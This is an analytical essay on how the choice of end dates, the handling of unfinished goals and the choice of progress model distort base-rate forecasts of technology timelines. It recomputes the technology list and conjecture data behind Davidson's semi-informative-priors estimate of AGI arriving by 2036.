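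Some of these changes corrected the test without changing the goal. Translators worked on whole documents long before 2018, so the critics of Microsoft's claim were asking machines to do the job translators already did. Matching the emotional spelling of a social media post is closer to a new demand. A forecaster can distinguish corrections from new demands by asking whether someone at the start of the effort would have considered the requirement part of the goal. Weaver, who was prepared to accept X per cent error, would probably have been satisfied long before 2025.

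The human standard is changing too. WMT encouraged the translators who wrote its 2026 reference texts to start from machine output and correct it. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge gave these edited translations an average rank of 1.3 among the competing entries, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. The edited translations may have ranked higher simply because they stay closer to the original, as edited machine translation tends to do. But if professionals normally work this way, "as good as a human translator" will come to mean as good as a human using machine translation, which is a higher standard than Microsoft set itself in 2018.

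Official targets for cancer, by contrast, became less ambitious. The 1970 resolution called for conquering cancer in six years. In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from the disease by 2015. The White House goal of 2022 was to cut the death rate by at least half over 25 years, which is also much easier to check. Slow progress seems to have lowered the threshold for cancer, while fast progress raised it for translation. A forecaster who always uses the current threshold will therefore tend to make fast-moving fields look slower than they were, and slow-moving ones look faster.

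## How mixing the two kinds of goal distorts the statistics

A hypothetical list of ten past goals contains five binary milestones, which took 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and five incremental goals. The incremental goals were also first demonstrated after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, but each took another 40 years to reach widespread use.

A forecaster who dates the incremental goals by first demonstration gets a median of 30 years for the whole list of ten goals. If the same forecaster dates the incremental goals by widespread use, their durations become 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 years, and the median for the list rises to 50. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 14 years to 24. Under Davidson's formula, this change in dating alone lowers a new project's estimated chance of success in its first decade from 25% to 17%.

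The median of 50 years has no clear meaning because half of the dates in the list mark a first success and half mark widespread use. If the binary milestones also took 40 years to spread, the median is 30 years to a first success and 70 years to widespread use. Adding incremental goals to the list would push the mixed median towards 70 and removing them would push it towards 30, so the result depends on which technologies the compiler happened to think of.

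### Leaving goals out or marking them unfinished

The forecaster could avoid choosing a threshold by dropping the incremental goals. The five binary milestones have a median of 30 years, the same as the full list under the first-demonstration rule, but only because the example gives both kinds of goal the same times. In a real list, the incremental goals may well be harder. Halving the number of cases also widens the margin of error on the average by about 40%.

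Another option is to keep every goal and mark some as unfinished. Suppose work on all ten began 60 years ago and the forecaster dates the incremental goals by widespread use. Two of them reached widespread use, after 50 and 60 years, and three haven't. Statisticians call an unfinished case right-censored, which means they know only that its duration exceeds some value. *Parameter inference from hitting times for perturbed Brownian motion* (Tamborrino, Ditlevsen and Lansky, 2014) gives the example of a medical study that ends while some of the patients are still alive.

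| Treatment of the incremental goals | Median of the list |
|---|---|
| Date all five by first demonstration | 30 |
| Date all five by widespread use | 50 |
| Drop all five | 30 |
| After 60 years, keep the three unfinished goals as "more than 60" | 50 |
| After 60 years, leave out the three unfinished goals | 40 |
| After 60 years, mark all five unfinished because nobody agrees on a threshold | More than 55 |

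Keeping the three unfinished goals gives the right median because a median depends only on the order of the durations, and these three belong at the long end whenever they finish. An average depends on the actual durations, so treating the three goals as if they finished today gives an average of 44 years instead of the true 50.

Leaving out unfinished goals distorts the median more when the list is younger. After 45 years, four of the binary milestones are complete, but none of the incremental goals has reached widespread use. The four completed milestones took a median of 25 years, half the true median.

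Mathematical conjectures show how large this effect can be. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved, so settling one is a binary milestone. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) covers 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and excludes open ones because they have no final duration. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) includes both kinds, using 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. It estimates that each open conjecture had about a 1% chance of being settled in any year, which implies an average wait of about 100 years.

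They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year. Under those two rates, the number of settled conjectures with a wait of τ years is proportional to

e^(−0.02τ) × e^(−0.01τ) = e^(−0.03τ)

The average wait among the settled conjectures is then 1/0.03, or 33 years. Recent conjectures outnumber old ones, and any recent conjecture that has been settled was settled quickly. A researcher who looked only at settled conjectures would therefore report a third of the true average wait.

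The Wikipedia list probably also has a bias in the other direction. Hisano and Sornette suspect that it omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, because those never had time to become famous. Omitting them makes the typical wait look longer, and nobody knows how many are missing.

### What a higher threshold costs

The 40-year gap in the ten-goal example was arbitrary. In a real case its size depends on how much harder the later threshold is and how fast the technology improves. Suppose performance starts at P₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is P₀e^(gt). It reaches a threshold B after

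t = ln(B/P₀) / g

A threshold k times as high takes ln(kB/P₀)/g years. Subtracting one from the other gives

extra years = ln(k) / g

The starting level and the original threshold cancel out, so the forecaster needs only the ratio between the two thresholds and the growth rate to calculate the extra time. Doubling the threshold adds 0.693/0.05, or about 14 years, if performance grows 5% a year, but only half a year if performance doubles every six months.

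If performance grows 5% a year, a threshold reached 40 years later is about 7.4 times as high. If performance doubled every six months, the same increase would take 1.4 years. Dating the incremental goals by widespread use would then move the median of the ten-goal list from 30 years to 30.7, so the choice of rule would hardly matter.

Real technologies cover almost this whole range of speeds. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost records for 66 products and estimated how fast each cost fell. The same formula works for a cost target, with k as the factor by which the target is lower.

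| Product | Continuous yearly rate of cost decline | Extra years to reach half the target cost | Extra years to reach a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 7 | 23 |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.05 | 14 | 46 |
| Electric cookers | 0.02 | 35 | 115 |

Most technologies are closer to the bottom of this table than the top. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) gives rates for 1,757 areas of technology, and more than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year. In those areas, if two people's thresholds for success differ by a factor of two, their dates will differ by more than five years. The rates are estimated from patent citations and calibrated on 30 technologies with measured performance, so the figure for any one area is rough.

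AI is among the faster-improving technologies. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), even a tenfold measurement error would shift forecast dates by only about two years.

Vague thresholds therefore matter most for slow technologies, as long as thresholds are about equally vague for fast and slow ones. But they may be vaguer for fast technologies, since people can easily disagree a thousandfold about the threshold for a product that has improved a millionfold. A thousandfold disagreement about transistors makes a difference of 14 years, the same as a twofold disagreement about geothermal power.

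The formula also assumes steady growth, but some measures have a ceiling. Five-year cancer survival in the United States is 70%, so it can never double. When progress slows near a ceiling, a higher threshold takes longer to reach than the formula predicts, and a threshold above the ceiling can never be reached.

### Waiting for luck and waiting for progress

Two goals with the same average duration can have very different prospects after decades of failure, depending on whether earlier work brings success closer.

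In the simplest model, each year has the same chance of success, p. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) uses rocket launches as an example of repeated trials. If every launch has the same chance of putting a satellite in orbit, the average number of launches needed is 1/p. A project with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of 49.5 years. Half of such projects finish between about 14 and 69 years after they start.

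Past failure tells a forecaster nothing about how near success is under this model. A project that has failed for 70 years still has an average of 50 to go. (In Davidson's model, by contrast, each failure makes success look further off.)

A forecast based on a constant yearly chance should count only the years still to come, which is easy to forget. Hisano and Sornette applied their 1% yearly rate to the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. But they were writing in 2012, and a 1% yearly chance gives only about 11% over 12 years. It gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, so they seem to have counted 41 years that had already passed without a solution. They mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but that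 growth would have had to raise the yearly chance above 4% to produce their figure. The problem was still open in late 2026.

The alternative is to treat success as the end of a journey. A project begins at a distance a from its threshold and moves towards it by an average of v a year, called the drift. Random variation, with a standard deviation of σ a year, speeds it up or sets it back. Lee and Whitmore describe an early use of this model by Tony Lancaster, who treated a strike as a gap between the positions of management and workers that closes unevenly until they settle. Statisticians call the time taken to reach the threshold a first-passage or first-hitting time. Its average and variance are

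mean = a/v

variance = aσ²/v³

The mean time is distance divided by speed, or a/v. A rough argument explains the variance. Over a/v years, the distance covered accumulates a variance of σ²a/v. Dividing a distance by v converts it to years, which divides its variance by v² and gives aσ²/v³.

With a = 10, v = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the average wait is again 50 years. The variance is 312.5, so the standard deviation is about 18 years, roughly a third of what the constant-chance model gives. Half of these projects finish between about 37 and 60 years after they start.

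| Years without success | Constant chance: average wait left | Constant chance: success in next 10 years | Accumulating progress: average wait left | Accumulating progress: success in next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 18% | 50 | Almost 0% |
| 30 | 50 | 18% | 23 | 25% |
| 50 | 50 | 18% | 16 | 44% |
| 70 | 50 | 18% | 14 | 50% |

Even with accumulating progress, a project that hasn't succeeded by its fiftieth year takes another 16 years on average, because the projects still running by then are mostly the ones that had bad luck. As projects run longer, the average remaining wait settles at 12.5 years.

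Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. With these numbers the project moves backwards in about a third of years. That could happen to the cost of a power station, but the best score any translation system has achieved can't fall. *Lifetime analysis with monotonic degradation* uses a version of the model for processes that never reverse.

Whether a goal is binary or incremental doesn't determine whether the constant-chance model or the accumulating model fits it. An exact completion date doesn't show that success came by luck. The moon landing was a binary milestone that followed years of accumulating progress. A chemist who tests compounds at random for an effect on tumours may be close to the constant-chance model, even though "cure cancer" is an incremental goal.

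Durations alone may not be enough to tell which model is right. Hisano and Sornette fitted both models to their conjectures and found no significant difference in fit. Yet the constant-chance model gives an average wait of 100 years with a standard deviation of about 100, while the accumulating model gives an average of 72 with a standard deviation of 47. A forecaster who also had a record of performance along the way could do better, because under the accumulating model that record shows how much progress is still needed.

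### Thresholds that recede

The accumulating model also shows what happens when people raise a threshold during the work, as they did for machine translation. If the threshold rises at half the speed of progress, the net drift in the 50-year example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the average wait doubles to 100 years. The standard deviation rises from 18 years to 50, because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift, v.

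Dates for slow technologies are hard to predict because the variance of the time needed to reach a goal is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. Farmer and Lafond's model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so halving a cost means lowering its logarithm by ln 2, or 0.693. Transistor costs had a drift of 0.50 a year and noise of 0.24, while electric cookers had a drift of 0.02 and noise of 0.04. The noise was six times as large for transistors, but the time needed to halve their cost has a standard deviation of about seven months, compared with about 12 years for cookers.

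A project can also drift away from its goal. Lee and Whitmore give the chance that it ever reaches the goal as e^(−2av/σ²), where v is now the speed at which it moves away. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose at a rate of 0.13 a year, with noise of 0.22. If that pattern continued, the chance of the cost ever falling to half its starting level would be about 2%. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they excluded nuclear electricity and 12 other products that showed no significant improvement. A forecaster who computed durations only from the remaining 53 would miss the possibility that a technology never reaches its goal.

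### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

A list that records only whether each goal is finished leaves out how far each goal had progressed, as well as the dates. Medical statisticians have studied a similar loss because doctors often reduce a measurement such as blood pressure to a label such as "hypertensive". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, explain that splitting a measure at its median weakens a study as much as discarding a third of its data. *Checking assumptions* gives a loss of 36% for one typical case and shows that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the average. For a bell-shaped measure, a cut that only one case in ten passes is equivalent to discarding about two thirds of the data.

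These percentages apply when a researcher tests whether the measure is related to something else, for example whether better-funded languages have better machine translation. They don't measure how many years off a base rate will be, but the underlying problem is the same. With a threshold of 20% of the market, a product at 19% counts as unfinished and one at 21% as finished, although they are almost identical. The product at 21% is also grouped with one that everyone owns.

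Using more categories preserves more information, though keeping the original measurements is better still. Altman and Royston say that four or five groups can keep most of the information, which supports Japan's use of a "partially realised" grade, even though the grade is vague.

*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that gives the most convincing result. It says this practice should never be used, but that a cut-off at the median or another percentile chosen in advance doesn't introduce bias. Forecasters have the same reason to choose their rule for end dates before looking up any dates.

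### Which way each error pushes

Some of these errors push an estimated duration up, some push it down, and some only add to the spread.

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Dating some goals by widespread use when the question is about first success | Longer |
| Raising thresholds as the technology improves | Longer |
| Listing only goals that became famous by resisting solution | Longer |
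| Dating goals by first demonstration when the question is about widespread use | Shorter |
| Leaving out unfinished goals, or averaging them in as if they finished today | Shorter |
| Picking the parts of a goal that succeeded early | Shorter |
| Making random mistakes about end dates | Wider spread only |
| Losing cases for reasons unrelated to their durations | Wider margin of error only |

Random mistakes do the least harm. The ten goals under the first-demonstration rule have an average of 30 years. If each end date were wrong by ten years, as often early as late, the average should stay near 30, while the standard deviation would rise from 14 years to about 17. A reader might mistake the extra spread for real differences between technologies, but a longer list would still bring the average closer to the true value.

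A longer list doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction. A thousand goals with the same pattern as the original ten, half of them dated by widespread use, would still have a median of 50 years, and the forecaster would be more confident in it.

Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel. Suppose the question is about first success, so the correct median for the ten goals is 30 years. A forecaster who dates the incremental goals by widespread use and leaves out the three that are unfinished after 60 years gets a median of 40. Restoring those three goals without changing the dating rule raises the median to 50, which is further from the correct answer.

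## Recomputing a published list of technology durations

Some of the durations behind the 75-year median in Davidson's report on AGI end at a first success, and others end at a certain level of use. The median comes from the reference class he weighted most heavily, ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. Dating all the examples by one rule changes the median a lot but changes the forecast for the next ten years much less, because AI research has already gone 70 years without producing AGI.

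### The list and its end dates

Davidson listed the examples in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. He called them an "intuition pump" and didn't claim the list was complete. He wanted to show that researchers have often achieved a great deal within a few decades, so it would be unreasonable to give AGI only a tiny chance of being developed within a century of work.

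The dates below come from the ten bullet points in the supplement's text and may not exactly match those used for the published median. The bullet on DNA has two end dates, 1957 and 2020. Counting both gives 11 intervals with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. Davidson published the same two figures, so he probably counted DNA twice. Counting it once, with the earlier date, gives a median of 72.5 years.

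| Example | Start | End | Years | Kind of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 | Level of use |
| Solar panels | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 | Level of use |
| DNA (later date) | 1927, its role unknown | 2020, fast sequencing, synthesis and editing | 93 | Level of ability |
| Periodic table | 1789, Lavoisier's list of elements | 1871, Mendeleev's table | 82 | Discovery |
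| Electrification | 1880, process begins in the US and Britain | 1960, process complete | 80 | Level of use |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model complete | 75 | Discovery |
| Computers | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion internet users | 70 | Level of use |
| Flight | 1900, no sustained, controlled flight | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 | First success at a later goal |
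| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes on sale | 62 | Level of ability |
| DNA (earlier date) | 1927, its role unknown | 1957, link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 | Discovery |
| Atomic bomb | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, first bomb | 15 | First success |

The atomic bomb's 15-year interval ends when one first worked. Steam engines, solar panels and computers already worked at the start of their intervals, which end when many people were using them, so those three intervals measure how long each technology took to spread. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water in 1712, so the 148 years listed for steam engines were not spent trying to build the first one.

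The levels of use are also inconsistent. Solar power counts as finished at 2.6% of the world's electricity, while steam has to supply 80% of American power. If solar power also had to reach 80%, it would still be unfinished after 145 years.

Discoveries can be hard to date too. For particle physics, Davidson treats the standard model, the theory of all the known particles and every force except gravity, as complete by 1970. Physicists more often date it to the mid-1970s, and they didn't detect the last particle it predicted, the Higgs boson, until 2012. Particle physics is the middle entry in the list, so its duration is the published median, and using either later date would raise that median to about 80.

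Many of the start dates mark a year when people were still ignorant of something, not the year they began working towards a goal. In 1895 no physicist was trying to explain the strong and weak nuclear forces, because nobody knew they existed. The bomb's interval begins in 1930, eight years before the discovery of fission. Counting from fission would shorten the interval from 15 years to seven. These entries fit poorly in a class of technologies that a field is "explicitly trying to build". Davidson acknowledged part of this problem when he suggested that goals announced in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

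### The median under two consistent rules

A forecaster who wants every duration to end at a first success or a discovery can use four entries as they stand: the atomic bomb (15 years), the earlier DNA date (30 years), particle physics (75 years) and the periodic table (82 years). Their median is 52.5 years.

Steam, solar panels, computers and electrification have to be left out, because their intervals start when the technology already worked. A forecaster could keep them by finding earlier start dates, but those are hard to agree on. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's original edition of the report, Davidson's reviewers suggested alternatives such as timing computers from Babbage to Turing and flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. The first general-purpose digital computer came 108 years after Charles Babbage described his Analytical Engine in 1837, but nine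 years after Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936.

Flight is the most problematic entry. The list measures it from 1900, before anyone had flown an aeroplane under control, to the Moon landing in 1969. Because the start date refers to aeroplanes, the Wrights' flight in 1903 is a better endpoint, although the Moon landing was also a first success. Without flight, the median is 52.5 years. Including it at 69 years raises the median to 69, while including it at three years lowers the median to 30. One entry can make this much difference because the list is so short and no other entry falls between 30 and 75 years.

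A forecaster who re-dates flight should treat antibiotics the same way. Doctors first cured serious infections with penicillin in the early 1940s, about 42 years after the start date. Adding this duration gives six, with a median of about 36 years. Counting Salvarsan, a synthetic drug for syphilis that went on sale in 1910, as the first antibiotic would lower the median to 22.5 years.

The other consistent rule is to keep only durations that end when a technology reaches some level of use. That leaves computers (70 years), electrification (80), solar panels (136) and steam (148), with a median of 108 years.

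| Rule | Durations counted | Median in years |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 | 75 |
| Level of use, list's own dates | 4 | 108 |
| First success or discovery, list's own dates | 4 | 52.5 |
| First success or discovery, flight and antibiotics re-dated | 6 | 36 |

None of these medians is a good base rate for AGI. Three of the four durations behind the figure of 52.5 are for scientific discoveries, and only the atomic bomb's is for a technology. Forecasting AGI in Davidson's sense requires a parity rule, but no duration on the list ends at parity. Dating everything by parity wouldn't make all the durations short. Solar power's would still be around 130 years, because it became as cheap as electricity from new fossil-fuel plants only in the 2010s.

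### From a duration to a probability

Davidson's model adapts a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the fraction of successes. If the sun has risen on three days out of three, the chance that it rises on the fourth is 4/5.

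If each year of AGI research counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson thought these probabilities were far too high, because very ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first decade. He kept the rule's one imaginary, or "virtual", success but added more virtual failures. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the first-trial probability is 1/N.

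After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), so the chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). For the year after that it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of m more failures is therefore

(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

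m / (N − 1 + n + m)

The formula reproduces three figures in Davidson's report. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, with 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020 and 16 more years to the end of 2036, it gives 16/379, or 4.2%. For first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/50, it gives 8.9% and 12%.

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the result. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but his best guess was 1/300, or about 0.3%. The 4% is roughly his probability of AGI by 2036 when trials are calendar years. A first-trial probability of 4% would mean that he had expected AGI to take about 24 years.

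With one virtual success, the median duration is N − 1 years, the same as the number of virtual failures. A list with a median of 75 years therefore has the same effect on the forecast as 75 more years of failed AI research. If M is the median, the formula becomes

m / (M + n + m)

The list determines M, and the history of AI determines n. The model gives a year of either the same weight.

### The next ten years

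By the end of 2026, AI research will have had 70 failed years, counting 2026 as a failure. The table gives the chance of AGI in the following ten years, calculated with the formula. For comparison, it also gives the chance of AGI in the first ten years, as someone using the same median in 1956 would have calculated it.

| Median duration | Where it comes from | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the ten years after 70 failures |
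|---|---|---|---|
| 108 years | Level of use | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 75 years | Published list | 12% | 6.5% |
| 52.5 years | First success, list's own dates | 16% | 7.5% |
| 40 years | A little above the re-dated list | 20% | 8.3% |
| 15 years | Everything as fast as the atomic bomb | 40% | 10.5% |
| Close to zero | Everything achieved almost at once | Close to 100% | 12.5% |

The end-date rule would have mattered a great deal in 1956. Reducing the median from 75 years to 15 would have raised the chance of success in the first decade from 12% to 40%. (Davidson's versions with several steps would give lower figures because they make very early success less likely.) After 70 failures, the same reduction raises the chance of success in the next decade only from 6.5% to 10.5%.

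The 70 failed years and the ten years ahead add 80 to the denominator whatever the list contains. Dividing the list's median by five, from 75 years to 15, therefore reduces the denominator from 155 to 95, a drop of less than two fifths. If the median is under 70 years, AI's own record counts for more than the list does.

A median can't be less than zero, so the denominator can't be less than 80, and the chance can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, whatever list is used. If every past technology had arrived almost immediately, the forecaster would have expected AGI to do the same. Seventy years of failure would have shown that AGI was much harder than expected, and the forecast would then depend entirely on those 70 years. Open Philanthropy's edition notes the same kind of limit, 16/80 or 20%, for Davidson's original forecast, which covered the 16 years after 64 years of failure.

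The probability has no similar lower limit. A median of 300 years gives 2.6%, and a median of 1,000 years gives 0.9%. A forecaster who thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is very small can therefore get that answer from this model by assuming that AGI was always likely to take centuries, but the 70 failed years alone can't justify such a small chance. Davidson likewise thought that the failures up to 2020 couldn't by themselves justify a chance below about 5%.

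### Assumptions behind the 12.5% limit

The limit of 12.5% depends on three of Davidson's choices, as well as on the number of years ahead.

One is the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly a forecaster learns from failure. With v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson illustrated this with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 50 failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. He thought the first drop was too large, since someone who began with a 1% yearly chance shouldn't be very surprised by 50 failures, and the last too small. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1 and expected few readers to go far outside 0.5 to 2.

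For the ten years after 2026, the highest possible chance is about 6.5% with half a virtual success and about 23% with two. With half a virtual success, the published median of 75 years gives about 4.9% instead. So the choice between half a virtual success and one matters about as much as the choice between the list's published median and its level-of-use median.

The start date has a larger effect. Davidson mostly counted from 1956, but he also considered 2000, roughly when a buyer with $1 billion could first afford as much computing power as he thought a human brain might use. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach before then would count only 26 failures by the end of 2026, and the limit becomes 10/36, or 28%. A median of 75 years then gives 9% and a median of 15 gives 20%, so the end dates on the list matter more than they do when counting from 1956.

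Davidson also tried replacing calendar years with a measure of effort, in which a research field growing at a typical 4.3% a year completes one trial a year and a faster-growing field completes more. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, equivalent to about 2.6 trials a year. This raised his central figure for 2036 from 4% to 8%. For the ten years after 2026, the same change raises the figure based on the published median of 75 years from 6.5% to about 9%.

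Faster growth doesn't change the limit if the growth has been steady, because it multiplies past failures and future chances equally. But if most of the growth is recent, more of the trials lie ahead, and the limit rises. Even within Davidson's model, 12.5% is therefore too low a limit for a forecaster who thinks AI research has sped up greatly in the last few years.

### The projects missing from the list

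Davidson chose all 11 examples because they had succeeded, a bias he pointed out himself. He wrote that he would ideally have measured how often research fields with ambitious goals succeed. He also called all four of his arguments about the first-trial probability, one from each reference class, "fairly weak".

Leaving out failures can change the median more than the choice of end dates does. Suppose a researcher found 11 comparable projects that had each gone on for a century without success. Adding them to the 11 published examples as unfinished cases would raise the median above 100 years. Nobody has compiled such a list, so the true number of failures might be much smaller or larger than 11.

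Davidson offered two reasons why AGI might resemble the successes. First, researchers usually abandon hopeless goals, so decades of sustained work suggest that a goal is promising. Second, most experts thought AGI was feasible. The first reason seems weaker, because people have sometimes pursued impossible goals for centuries. Davidson's reviewers suggested a reference class of ancient ambitions that included immortality and cheaply turning lead into gold. He wasn't sure what first-trial probability that class would give.

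He did allow roughly for failures. The 78-year average suggested a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50, and he used 1/50 as his optimistic estimate. For his conservative estimate, he divided by three to account for the failures missing from the list, then went lower because AGI might be harder than anything on the list or might require thousands of specialised systems. He ended at 1/300, which was also his best guess after considering all four reference classes.

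The factor of three was a judgment, and it matters more than the end-date rule. The table applies the factor to each median based on the list's own dates.

| End-date rule | Chance in ten years, no allowance for failures | Chance in ten years, first-trial probability divided by three |
|---|---|---|
| Level of use | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| As published | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| First success or discovery | 7.5% | 4.2% |

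The list overstates the time to first success because some of its durations end when a technology reached a certain level of use, and understates it because failures are left out. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only the end dates may make the published estimate worse. That correction raises the estimate from 6.5% to 7.5%, but if Davidson's factor of three is about right, the figure for first success should be nearer 4%.

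This criticism weakens the 75-year figure more than it weakens Davidson's own conclusion. He mainly used the list to argue that AGI deserved more than a 3% chance within its first 100 years, which requires a first-trial probability above about 1/3000. Every median in this recalculation is consistent with that. But the list can't support the claim that an ambitious technology typically takes 75 years.

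### Mathematical conjectures

One of Davidson's other reference classes, mathematical conjectures, consists almost entirely of binary milestones. One exception is Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but the referees couldn't check all of it, and his team didn't finish a computer-checked version until 2014. Kepler made the conjecture in 1611, so using 2014 instead of 1998 as the end date lengthens the duration by only about 4%.

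The data come from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), an AI Impacts study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. AI Impacts collected the conjectures in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It analysed them with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating those still open as unfinished cases. For each age at which someone settled a conjecture, the method takes the conjectures still open at that age and calculates what share remained open afterwards. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the fraction of conjectures that stay open beyond it.

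A curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results well. If the yearly chance of settling a conjecture is constant, this half-life implies a chance of about 1/169, which Davidson rounded to 1/170.

He used this yearly chance directly as a first-trial probability. In his model, though, a first-trial probability of 1/170 gives a median of 169 years, much longer than the 117 years in the data. The two figures differ because Bergal's curve assumes a constant yearly chance, while Davidson's model lowers its estimate after each failure.

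| Way of using the conjecture data | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance fixed at 1/170 | 5.7% |
| First-trial probability of 1/170, then 70 failures | 4.0% |
| Median of 117 years, then 70 failures | 5.1% |

The third method is the fairest comparison with the technology list because it also starts from a median. It gives 5.1%, compared with 6.5% for the published list and 7.5% for the list's first successes and discoveries.

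Selection can bias the data even when end dates are sharp. Bergal warns that people may remember an old conjecture more readily if somebody solved it, and that unusually hard problems may become famous because they are hard. The first bias makes conjectures look easier to settle than they are, and the second makes them look harder. There is also little data on conjectures that stayed open for a very long time.

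Davidson considered these data better than those for any other class, but he gave the class the least weight because he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like developing AGI. The historical rate may also be out of date now that AI is helping to settle conjectures, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which Fortune (2026) reported a counterexample in July. Davidson's two remaining classes don't depend on durations, so a forecaster can't check their results by re-dating the examples on his list. One is based on how often a technology has transformed work and society, and the other on how many such technologies researchers could plausibly produce in a decade. He used them only to set upper bounds on the chance of AGI by 2036, both 9%.

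## When to replace a duration statistic with a measured rate of progress

Davidson's model deliberately uses no information about what today's AI systems can do. He says a model of this kind is of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come, because they can then compare the fraction at different dates, work out the rate of progress and extrapolate. His examples are the number of transistors on a chip and American economic output per person, which have both risen fairly steadily for decades.

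The model also helps little with a goal that has clear precursors, meaning visible signs that come long before success. Nobody can build a city on Mars without first sending many ships there. Since nobody has done that, a forecaster can rule out a Martian city in the next few years, regardless of the record of other ambitious projects. Davidson thinks his model could still help estimate when unmistakable signs of such a city will first appear.

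### Why a year without success may mean little

Someone in 1989 could have used Intel's past progress to estimate when a chip would hold a billion transistors. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300, and its 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million, so the number had doubled about every two years. At that rate, the 9.7 further doublings needed to reach a billion would have taken until 2008. Intel passed a billion in 2006.

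A forecaster who ignored the transistor counts and used Davidson's formula would have done much worse. With a median of 20 years, the formula initially gives a 1/21 chance of success per year. After 18 years without success, that chance falls to 1/39, even though chips improved more than 500-fold in that time.

If success was not a real possibility in a given year, failure that year is almost no evidence that the goal is hard. Suppose a goal has a 20% chance of success this year if it is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard. A failure then multiplies the odds that it is easy by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. But if performance is still a thousandth of what even an easy goal requires, the chance of success this year is close to zero either way, and a failure leaves the odds almost unchanged. In that case, the forecaster learns much more from how far performance rose during the year.

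Davidson's model has no input for that rise. In one version, he counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to train an AI system as a trial. So a year in which computing grows rapidly but AGI doesn't arrive counts as many failures, however much the systems improved. He also acknowledges that fast growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign of good progress, and that none of his versions allows for this.

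When he added the assumption that nobody would build AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. It fell partly because 11 years remained instead of 16, and partly because five more years had passed without AGI. The estimate would have been the same whatever AI systems had learned to do in those five years, short of AGI.

### The objection to yes-or-no trials

In the simple model, every year of AI research is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the forecaster gradually learns how biased it is. Critics object that the chance of inventing something changes as earlier work accumulates. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric lighting for centuries without making a bulb, because they had no source of current. Thomas Edison had a good chance because others had been making wires glow with electricity for more than 70 years before he started.

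The light bulb also offers some support for the coin analogy. Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials for a better filament before settling on bamboo, and each test was something like an independent trial. But these tests took up only a short period near the end of the work, and Davidson's model covers all of it.

Davidson agrees that a realistic model would have AGI arrive in stages, each building on the last. The easiest repair is to start counting failures later. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years can start in 1966. He admits this is only partly satisfactory, since the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. A forecaster can also use a version of the model with several parts or steps, which makes early success very unlikely.

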